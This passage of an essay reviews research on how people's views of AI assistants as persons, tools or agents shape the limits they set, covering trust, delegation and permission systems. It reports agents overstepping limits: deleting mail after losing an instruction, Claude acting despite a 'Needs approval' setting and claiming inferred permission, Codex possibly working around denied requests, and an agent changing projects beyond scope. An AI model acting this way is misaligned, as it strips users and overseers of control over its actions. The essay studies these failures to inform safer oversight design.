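People sometimes leave out a limit on purpose. In two other experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people hand the die-roll reports to simpler software and varied how they instructed it. When people reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they had to write a rule for each number, about half when they chose example data to train the software, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

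The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. A user who tells an assistant to "get the best refund you can" may likewise prefer not to think about how it does so. Reminding such a user to add "honestly" would not help much, because they left it out for convenience rather than by oversight.

### Expecting the assistant to choose as people do

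Many tasks involve choices that are neither honest nor dishonest, such as how much risk to take or how generously to settle a complaint. If users expect the assistant to choose much as people would, they may see no reason to state a preference.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested this expectation. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems when acting for a human user. The researchers then compared the average human choice, the average prediction and GPT-4o's average choice. Their measure is 0 when the prediction matches the human choice and 1 when it matches GPT-4o's.

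Suppose people give away $30 of $100 on average, the model gives away $50, and people predict it will give away $35. The prediction is a quarter of the way from the human choice to the model's, so the score is 0.25. These amounts are invented, but participants in the experiment also thought, on average, that the model's choices were more similar to human choices than they were.

Participants did not write instructions, so the experiment tests what they believe, not what they would leave out. If the belief carries over to writing instructions, someone who lets an assistant answer complaints would not specify how much it may offer customers, and would notice the omission only when it offers too much.

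### One success and what people infer from it

An employer who has seen a secretary handle one difficult letter well can reasonably hand over similar letters. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make the same inference about a language model. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, and could revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question.

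For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their inferences, so the researchers used software to find pairs more likely to have an effect. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task. People's inferences followed consistent patterns that software could partly predict.

These inferences matter because they determine what people ask a model to do. The researchers express a model's performance in use as:

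performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of the work people give model f that consists of question x, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model can therefore perform worse in practice if its successes lead people to give it questions it can't answer.

In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets correct answers every time. If the user assumes the second model can do all three and gives it equal numbers of problems of each kind, a third of its answers will be wrong.

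Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better than smaller ones did. When mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. A large model's fluent answer to a hard question might similarly lead a user to leave out a constraint.

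Yue's test inbox shows how this can happen with an agent. She said that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had succeeded there for weeks. A bigger inbox means more hours of the same work for a human secretary, but an agent that has to summarise its own conversation can fail in a new way. Yue didn't limit the scope of the task, for example by telling the agent to work on the 50 oldest newsletters and stop.

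People can also infer too much from a failure. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people expect AI to struggle where a person would. They found that potential users trusted an AI much less when its unhelpful answers were unlike a person's, even though those answers were no less informative than other unhelpful ones. In their view, making an AI seem human can backfire by encouraging this expectation.

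Treating the assistant as a person can therefore lead users to set too many constraints as well as too few. A user who sees the assistant make a basic mistake with a date may forbid it to use the calendar, even though it may be very reliable at finding free times.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) examined how people react to this unevenness. In the study, 577 people used AI to generate diagrams on either easier or harder tasks, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the results. People who saw more errors used the AI less. This is sensible if the errors are typical, but a user who has only seen the assistant succeed at easy tasks gets no such warning.

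*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition when people take competence at one part of a job as competence at the whole. The paper suggests that anthropomorphism can make this worse, because many human abilities carry over from one task to another. One of its examples is relying on a companion chatbot for safe help during a mental health crisis. A chatbot's skill at friendly conversation is little evidence of how it will respond to an emergency.

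### Where the person view works

Despite these failures, treating an assistant as a person is often a reasonable way to predict what it will do. Current models can usually work out what a short request means, including much that the user doesn't say. Without this ability, a mailbox owner would have to define "old" and "mail" as carefully as a programmer would.

There is also a theoretical case for this. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who behave more or less in character. In its 2026 work on persona selection, Anthropic argues that training an assistant largely selects and refines one such character, so asking what that character would do can help predict what the model will do. A user who expects a conscientious assistant to be careful with a lease is making this kind of prediction.

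The tax experiment offers some support. Models complied less often with requests to cheat on tax than with requests to misreport die rolls, and Köbis and colleagues suggest this is because the tax problem invoked well-known ethical norms. If so, a model's caution depends partly on whether a situation resembles wrongs that people have written about, much as one would expect on the person view.

The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues can also be read as support for the person view. The instruction to wait survived compaction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 2 of those. In the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost, the agent deleted mail in 28 and deleted nothing in 47. In those 47, it may have inferred that a user who asked for suggestions did not want deletions, or it may not have reached that step.

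Even on the favourable reading, deleting mail in 28 of 75 sessions would be a terrible record for a secretary.

The theory of character also explains little about memory. A conscientious character acts on what it knows, and compaction changes what is in the model's context. A user could be right about the assistant's character and still lose the lease if compaction removed details the assistant needed.

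Users also cannot rely on asking the assistant about its values, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model's statements about harm did not match what it did. An assistant's answer to "Would you ever delete something important?" is weak evidence of what it will do in the mailbox, even though the question is a natural one to ask a new secretary.

The person view could become more accurate if developers built models to suit it. Vafa and colleagues propose that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably, even if another model answers more questions correctly. If a mailbox assistant were built this way, good work on a small inbox would be evidence that it would also do well on a large one. Until then, a user who moves from a small inbox to a large one has to write the limit that a secretary would not need.

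## What people omit when they treat the assistant as a tool

People who treat an assistant as a tool have good reason to write down every limit, because they don't credit it with any judgement. But they also leave constraints out, because they don't expect a tool to act on its own initiative. For example, nobody tells a clean-up command not to answer letters. As with the person view, no study has counted these omissions directly. The evidence comes from older research on trust in automated machines, a few recent experiments with language models and a survey about the names of driver-assistance systems.

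### Limits that an ordinary tool does not need

An ordinary tool stays idle between commands. When a user runs a mail program's clean-up command, pressing the button is the only approval needed. The user doesn't have to set a scope limit or a stopping condition, because the command can affect only the open folder and stops by itself.

An assistant told to "clear out my old mail" lacks the built-in limits of a clean-up command. It might move on to the calendar or cancel a subscription, and if it runs on a schedule, it might start again next week. It may also open a letter from the user's doctor to decide whether the letter still matters, so the user needs to limit what it can read, which the command never required.

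People also expect a tool to treat similar things alike, so they can learn a lot from a quick check. If the command wrongly removes mail from the landlord, it does so every time, and the user will soon notice. A language model might keep nine of the landlord's messages and delete the tenth because of how it was worded.

Suppose an assistant misfiles a share p of messages, with each mistake independent of the others. A user who checks k messages has this chance of seeing at least one mistake:

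1 − (1 − p)^k

If the assistant misfiles 1 message in 100, a user who checks ten messages has about a 10% chance of seeing a mistake. They would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance. A user who expects uniform results will check the first ten and stop, and has no reason to add an instruction like "put anything you are unsure about in a separate folder".

Showing people how responses vary may help. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants who saw ten responses to one prompt compared them. One valued the extra confirmation, and another said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten responses come from the same model and can share a mistake.

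### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish three mistakes people make with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system or to make biased decisions. A user who never checks what the assistant deleted is misusing it. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, and a user who bans the assistant from the mailbox after a single bad suggestion may be doing this. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the people left in it will perform, and it can cause both misuse and disuse.

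False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the real problem is. Suppose an assistant must ask the user about any message that might be important. If 5 of 1,000 old messages are important, and the assistant asks about those 5 and 5% of the rest, the user gets about 55 questions, of which only one in 11 concerns an important message. After a morning of this, many people would remove the requirement to ask.

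*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. A crew that trusts a system too much may fail to intervene when it malfunctions. This happened on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned and then ran aground. Operators also reject useful machines when they trust them too little, as some did with automated controllers in paper mills.

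Functional specificity, Lee and See's term for whether a person's trust distinguishes one function from another, matters even more to someone writing constraints. A user who trusts the whole assistant equally will probably give it as much freedom to send mail as to sort it. A user whose trust is more specific can let it sort freely but insist on reading every message before it goes out.

Trust in a system can rest on what it has done so far (performance), how it works (process) or why its makers built it (purpose). For a clean-up command, performance and process support each other, because the user can watch it work and read its rule in the settings. A user who treats an assistant as the same kind of tool has only its performance to go on. Several weeks of good results then seem to confirm that the assistant follows a fixed rule, although it doesn't.

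A user's general trust in machines, however, is a poor guide to how closely they will check an AI assistant. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

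### Whether people expect machines to be perfect

A well-known explanation for both misuse and disuse is the "perfect automation schema", associated with Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues. The schema holds that people know humans make mistakes but expect machines to work perfectly, so they trust a machine more at first and lose more trust when it fails. The literature comparing trust in humans with trust in machines includes a 2007 review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*. If the schema applied to AI assistants, users would begin with no quality checks and then, after one lost letter, forbid almost everything.

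The schema may combine two separate beliefs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research that distinguished high expectations of automation from the belief that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. Only the second belief predicted a loss of trust after errors. A user can therefore expect a lot from an assistant and still trust it after an occasional mistake.

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, tested the schema in three experiments with 823 people in total. Participants assessed loan applications, X-ray images or containers in a simulated chemical plant. Before each final decision, they saw a recommendation attributed to an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Half the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation, and the other half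 saw only correct ones.

| Average trust score | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-ray images | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical plant | 79 | 67 | 67 |

People trusted the human most in every experiment. A wrong recommendation tended to lower trust, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people forgave the human more easily. Participants also underestimated how good the advice was. In the X-ray task, they estimated its reliability at 77% on average, when it was 90% or 100%.

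This result may differ from earlier work partly because the human here was an expert in the subject, unlike in the earlier studies. In *Putting a human in the loop*, however, 66% of participants who had to hand over a decision chose an algorithm over another person, although they knew the two were equally accurate. They also followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely. What people expect of a machine seems to depend heavily on which human they compare it with and what they know about its record.

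People's trust in conventional software may not extend to language models. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compared a language model with a classical planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions by formal rules. Participants trusted the classical planner much more, before and after the study's intervention, and the researchers conclude that correctness is a key influence on trust. Adding explanations to the language model's plans made no detectable difference.

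A user may skip a quality check without believing that the assistant is perfect. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users, people often verified outputs that mattered to them professionally or personally but typically accepted answers to everyday questions and minor tasks unchecked. That is a sensible way to spend limited time, but a task that looks minor can still do serious damage. An assistant asked to clear out old mail, for example, could delete the user's lease.

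### Regret over an email that was sent as requested

There is stronger evidence that people leave gaps because they expect a tool not to act on its own. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used the agent OpenClaw for five tasks and rated each from 1 to 5. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that could take so many kinds of action. The researchers chose the tasks, so the study shows how the students felt about delegating them, not which ones they would have delegated.

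| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to anyone. All 20 students named this as a concern, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, meaning that the user accepts the result but regrets that the agent acted without approval.

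The students' task was to have the email sent, so the agent did not go beyond its instructions. One student acknowledged having "prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written" but still thought it should have waited for a review. The agent had behaved like a tool, which is how the students had used it. They wished only afterwards that it had paused, as a careful colleague might have. Adding "show me the draft first" to the prompt would have made it do so.

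In two other tasks, students left out the kinds of constraints that people would omit if they saw the assistant as a tool. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a new file, which a scope limit could have prevented. Several were uneasy that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline, and none of them had been told to set an information boundary.

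High stakes alone did not make students want the agent to ask them first. Submitting the wrong coursework could lower a student's grade, but the agent only identified the files, and students could check its answer before acting on it. Sending the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and the study can't separate the effects of those two properties.

The study also can't rule out simpler explanations for part of the result. The email task had the lowest success score, so some of the lost trust may be due to the agent's poorer performance on it. All participants did the tasks in the same order, and they gave their ratings after seeing this particular agent send email unannounced.

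A larger experiment found little sign that people avoid delegating risky actions. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) gave 73 students 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. Fifty had an AI assistant and could either use it or do the work themselves. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for deletions, the same as for looking things up, compared with 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for updating them. These differences were not statistically significant. About half of the variation in use was between students, so use depended much more on the student than on the task.

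The records belonged to an experiment, so deleting the wrong one had no consequences for the students. Counting messages also doesn't measure how carefully people wrote them, since "delete this post and nothing else" counts the same as "delete it". But the two studies are compatible, because people may readily hand over a risky action and realize only afterwards that they wanted to approve it first. Dizon and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on users to avoid delegating risky actions, and should build confirmations, previews and undo functions into the assistant's side of the application.

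### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

With driver-assistance systems, too, a product's name changes the limits people think apply. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about five systems that can steer and control speed at the same time but still require the driver's full attention. Each driver answered questions about two of the systems' names, chosen at random.

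The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) told the drivers only the systems' names and published the results in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. For taking a nap, the figures were 6% and 3%. Random assignment makes the name the likely cause of the difference, although people also associate "Autopilot" with what they have heard about Tesla.

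A name can make people think a system has more limits than it does, or fewer. Only 27% of respondents thought it was safe to let go of the wheel with Cadillac's hands-free system, "Super Cruise" (Autoblog, 2019). "Autopilot" sounds like a machine rather than a person, so giving an assistant a plain technical name may do little to make users cautious if the name suggests that it can manage alone.

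In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted on the same concern, deciding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that the company has stopped using the term in its marketing there. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which includes a limit in the name. A mailbox assistant could similarly be called "Mail Cleaner (asks before deleting)", provided it does ask.

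The parallel is imperfect because mailbox owners have to set the limits themselves. A driver misled by a name ignores the carmaker's existing rule to watch the road, whereas a mailbox owner misled by a name fails to write a rule that no manual or warning light will supply. The survey also measured what drivers believed was safe, not what they did.

Names probably matter less once people own the product. In a later IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, according to The Autopian, 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable not watching the road, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Yet few people in the telephone survey had wanted to let go of the wheel after hearing the name Super Cruise. The two surveys asked different questions, and owners had chosen their own cars, but people probably learn more from months of using a system that allows hands-free driving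 than from its name. Users of AI assistants may likewise form habits based on whether the software usually stops to ask.

### What the tool view gets right

People who operate a tool generally accept responsibility for the result. In experiments by Rieger and colleagues, people gave the human expert responsibility scores of 4.4 to 5.1 and the AI scores of 2.7 to 3.7, about the same as the conventional software. People who hold a machine less responsible don't necessarily hold themselves more responsible. However, when Wiles and colleagues called the AI a tool, managers with AI agents on their organisation charts kept more responsibility and checked more carefully. A user who feels responsible for a lost lease has more reason to write the rule that would have prevented the loss.

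The tool view can also make instructions more exact. The long instructions that Petridis and colleagues collected show how exact instructions can become, although the beliefs behind them were closer to the agent view. The command "Move everything in Promotions from before 2024 to the archive" specifies the folder, the date and the action, but not whether the assistant may also unsubscribe from the senders.

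### When detailed instructions do harm

Detailed steps can make things worse when the situation changes. Suppose a user tells the assistant to move everything in Promotions to the trash, empty the trash, and then report how much space is free. The user believes Promotions holds only advertisements, but the mail service has also sorted a notice from the landlord into it. An assistant that follows the steps will permanently delete the notice. If the user had only asked it to free some space, it might have seen the notice and left it alone.

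Longer lists of steps depend on more assumptions. In a made-up example, if each of ten steps independently has a 97% chance of still being right when the assistant reaches it, all ten will be right only about 74% of the time. The chance that at least one step is wrong grows with each added step and with the time between writing the list and carrying it out.

Lee and See write that trust lets people in organisations replace fixed procedures with expectations about goals, which makes it easier to adapt to unforeseen events. A user who gives the assistant a procedure instead of a goal loses that flexibility. The trade-off is worthwhile for a routine job with a stable folder, but not for a task that lasts weeks.

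A detailed plan can also look safer than it is. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied agents that followed a plan for everyday tasks such as booking a flight. According to Dizon and colleagues, the agents were useful when the plan was good and users stayed involved. *Assistant or Actor?* adds that people easily misjudged agents whose plans seemed plausible but contained subtle errors. Users may similarly assume that their own instructions are complete because the steps are neatly listed.

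Limits usually hold up better than steps when something unexpected happens. "Never delete anything permanently" protects the landlord's notice whichever folder it is in. Some limits also stop fitting, as "contact nobody before Monday" does when a message arrives with a Friday deadline. For both limits and steps, it helps to give the reason and say what to do if the instruction no longer fits: "I only want to free some space, so if a step would remove anything personal, stop and tell me." Without that sentence, the assistant's next step would be to empty the trash. A user who sees the assistant as a tool may still find the sentence odd, because it relies on judgement that a tool doesn't have.

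## How people set limits on an assistant that can act

Someone who holds the agent view expects the assistant to choose its own steps and doesn't count on it to hesitate over any of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike impressions of AI, describes a similar idea, the "agentic tool", which acts with some independence but need not have a humanlike mind. A user who sees the assistant this way has the most reason to set limits. Whether those limits prevent anything depends on how they are applied to the assistant's actions and on what the user does when the assistant asks for permission.

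### How a limit reaches an action

Suppose a user tells the assistant never to delete mail permanently. This instruction is part of the text the model reads, and compaction can remove it before the model chooses its next step. If the instruction is still there, the model must recognise that a step called "empty trash" would break it, and must give it more weight than the request to clear out the mailbox. If any of this goes wrong, the model sends a command to delete, and the mail service carries it out because it receives only the command, not the user's instruction.

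Agents act by calling tools, which are operations such as "send message" or "delete file" that other software provides. A separate program can enforce a permission by checking each call against the user's settings, then forwarding it, holding it for approval or blocking it. The check works even if the model has lost or misunderstood the rule.

Yan built a program of this kind. A language model reads each tool's name, description and inputs, and labels what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete things. The user sets each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and the program applies that setting whenever the agent calls a tool labeled with that action. If several settings apply, the program uses the strictest one. If the label is missing or doubtful, the program asks the user.

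Wrong labels are the main weakness. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, so the program can't distinguish harmless uses from risky ones. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. To prevent permanent deletion, connecting the assistant through a mail permission that excludes it is safer.

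### Settings that promise more control than they give

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own limits on agents and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They examined how users specify a limit, how the system derives an internal rule from it, and how it enforces that rule.

A limit can become weaker between the time a user sets it and the time the system applies it. Some systems copy the user's choice exactly, while others have an AI model interpret the user's words or predict the limits from the task. Some then rely on the agent to comply, some have a second AI model review its actions, and some use ordinary code that applies the rule the same way each time. A sentence typed into a settings page could therefore become an enforced permission or only an instruction to the agent, and the user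 may not be able to tell which.

Twelve of the 21 systems were designed to save users effort, but only five of those twelve had deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code or the user decided whether an action could go ahead. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. That is a problem for anyone who expects to learn from mistakes. For example, a mailbox owner may discover only after a month that the assistant should not have had access to the archive.

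The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026 mostly asked users to approve actions one at a time. But the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and when the researchers asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool entirely.

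ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode always asked before using a tool that needed permission, but its agent mode worked through a remote browser that had no permission settings and could open Gmail without asking. A user who had restricted access to Gmail in chat mode would have had no protection in agent mode.

A draft does little harm, and both gaps may have closed since, because these products change quickly. The gaps still show why users need to know what a setting covers as well as its name. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was clearer on this point. Its automatic review had a labelled switch and was off by default.

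### An 18-action day with an assistant

Even a limit that software enforces perfectly can fail if it leaves the decision to the user. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and calendar tasks, and the study took about 11 minutes on average, including questionnaires. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action but not whether Yan had classed it as overreach.

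One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 had help from a language model. It let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to them. The remaining 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

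People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, nearly all necessary actions went ahead.

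Participants' rules allowed little overreach without a user's approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This table gives the share of prompts that people approved for each overreach action:

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
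|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

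The group that was asked to approve every action approved 40% of these prompts and blocked 60% of the overreach. If people with their own rules had approved prompts at the same rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach instead of 40%.

It is unclear why they approved so much more. They saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask", so the count left out people who had chosen "never". But this can't explain the whole difference. Of the 35 people, 19 were asked about the lounge pass and approved it. That is 54% even if everyone who saw no prompt would have refused, well above the 32% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, though Yan did not collect their reasons.

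The rules also saved little time, although they cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. In Yan's count, which included the time spent setting the rules, people spent 129 seconds on decisions instead of 142, a difference that could be due to chance. The savings might grow over weeks of use, because people would set the rules only once.

### Having a preference and committing to a rule

Yan describes the main problem as a gap between preference and commitment. People may know what they would like the assistant to do and still be unwilling to commit to it in advance. Choosing "Ask" lets them decide later, but it doesn't block any action until they refuse.

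Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples from each category. In the group that set rules, participants answered "allow" or "never" to both examples in 22 cases, but they set the corresponding rule in only 11 of these. People also changed their minds later, approving 24 of the 56 prompts about overreach that matched an example they had earlier answered with "never".

It can be reasonable to avoid a broad "never" rule, because it also blocks useful actions. A mailbox owner who forbids all deletion, for example, can't have the assistant throw out obvious junk. The 16 broad "never" rules in the study stopped 11 actions that the tasks needed. But people also avoided "never" for access to private information, which none of the tasks required. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", though they did not know in advance what the assistant would need.

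Narrower rules would be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the system could offer to send that person messages without asking, while still asking about new recipients. A mailbox owner could forbid permanent deletion but let the assistant move advertisements to the trash.

The study has several limits. The money and private data were imaginary, so approving a lounge pass cost participants nothing. The study also counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not it was harmful or unwanted. Most people in every group approved the call to the airport. Some may have thought it helpful, and approving such an action can be a sensible change of plan.

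Yan also added participants late in the study and put them all in the group with its own rules, so assignment was not fully random. In the original random sample, that group had only 16 people, but the differences were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show whether writing the rules was what led to more approvals.

Everyone read that their job was "like supervising a new assistant", so the experiment did not test whether seeing the assistant differently would change the rules people set. It did show that users' impressions are a poor guide to how well they are protected, because people in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

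### What experienced users watch and what they refuse

Many software practitioners use agents every day, and the limits they set depend on the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than change them. In the survey, 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant administrator rights. For deletion, 69% were less likely to give permission, though only 23% ruled it out. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups in case a deletion went wrong.

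They were less strict about reviewing permission requests than about setting rules. Only 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true level of attention may be lower. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. The paper also cites a finding that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts.

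Practitioners understood agents mainly through visible results. In the survey, 73% thought they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Most reviewed the changes an agent had made, which can reveal a file it edited but not one it only read.

Some problems arose even though the agent stayed within its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

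Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had worked around the refusals. "Deny" can mean "don't use this command" or "don't do this by any method", and clicking the button doesn't tell the assistant which one the user means. An assistant refused permission to delete some old emails might archive them instead, even though the mailbox owner wanted them to stay in the inbox.

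A user who cares about those messages has reason both to remove the assistant's ability to delete them and to tell it to leave them where they are. An enforced permission reliably blocks the routes it covers. Because it may not cover them all, the user also needs an instruction to express the broader refusal, though the model may not follow it.

### When an agent asks for too much

Seeing an agent make mistakes can make people more cautious. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 203 people who were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided which of their data the assistant could share with services such as a travel-booking tool. Five of these included requests for data the task did not need.

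When the assistant asked only for necessary data, 17.2% of people never chose "always share". When it also asked for unnecessary data, this rose to 25.6%. Part of the rise may have come from people seeing fewer scenarios of the second kind, and so having fewer chances to choose "always share". But more people also chose "never share" at least once (79% compared with 68%), which fewer chances can't explain.

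Participants became more cautious only up to a point, and 97% shared something unnecessary at least once. When they wrongly believed the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. People can learn to set a limit from a mistake only if they recognise they made one. Real users may be even less careful, because Wu and colleagues asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them that the assistant might collect too much.

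Participants' choices were consistent enough for a model to predict them with 85% accuracy, and Wu and colleagues propose an assistant that would learn to handle permissions for its user. This would reduce interruptions, but accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, including any unwise choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people can approve requests repeatedly because they are tired or short of time, so repeated approvals should not by themselves count as permission for future actions. A system trained on such approvals could allow actions the user would otherwise have refused.

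### What people want to keep for themselves

People set some limits for reasons other than risk. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various everyday tasks they would hand to an AI agent. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average was highest for travel, at 2.40, and lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51, where 32% of answers were "none".

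People who trusted the agent more wanted to delegate more, while those who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. A mailbox owner might similarly want to answer a sister's letters personally, and would still need that limit even if the assistant proved reliable.

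For most tasks, people wanted the AI's help but also wanted to keep some control. They handed the whole task to the AI in only 15% of answers. One participant wanted an assistant to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call such arrangements bounded autonomy.

However, few people spelled out this kind of control. When the researchers asked those open to some automation how the AI should do the task, they told it to act or produce the result itself in 48% of the usable answers, but explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule its work in only 8.8%. The question did not ask for limits, and the answers were not instructions to a real agent. Still, this is some evidence that people can want a say in a task without thinking to mention it. The share of answers handing over the whole task was highest for communication,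 at 25%. Yet when an agent in *Assistant or Actor?* sent an email as requested, nearly all the students wanted a preview.

### Trusted colleague or risky insider

Users who see the assistant as a person may also set stricter limits, depending on what kind of person they imagine. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat models as they treat insiders, people whose legitimate access lets them do serious damage. A model doesn't have to be malicious to do damage, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or be compromised.

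Nadella's recommendations draw on how companies already manage powerful employees, by establishing who is acting, limiting what they can reach and recording what they do. He thinks the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". He says the controls should be outside the model, no model should be solely responsible for checking its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. That last control would have helped the Meta researcher who could not stop her agent from her phone.

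For the mailbox, this could mean giving Alex access only to the Promotions folder, preventing it from emptying the trash, and keeping a log that it can't edit. A user who believes that Alex has a secretary's judgement could still set these limits in case that judgement fails.

In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, checking was weaker under the "AI employee" label at firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts. According to Krass, 31% of the managers surveyed already describe AI as a teammate or employee. "Employee" and "insider" are both human roles, but an employee is someone the firm has chosen and presumably vetted, while "insider risk" implies that vetting is not enough. How strictly people limit an assistant may therefore depend less on whether they see it as human than on which role they give it.

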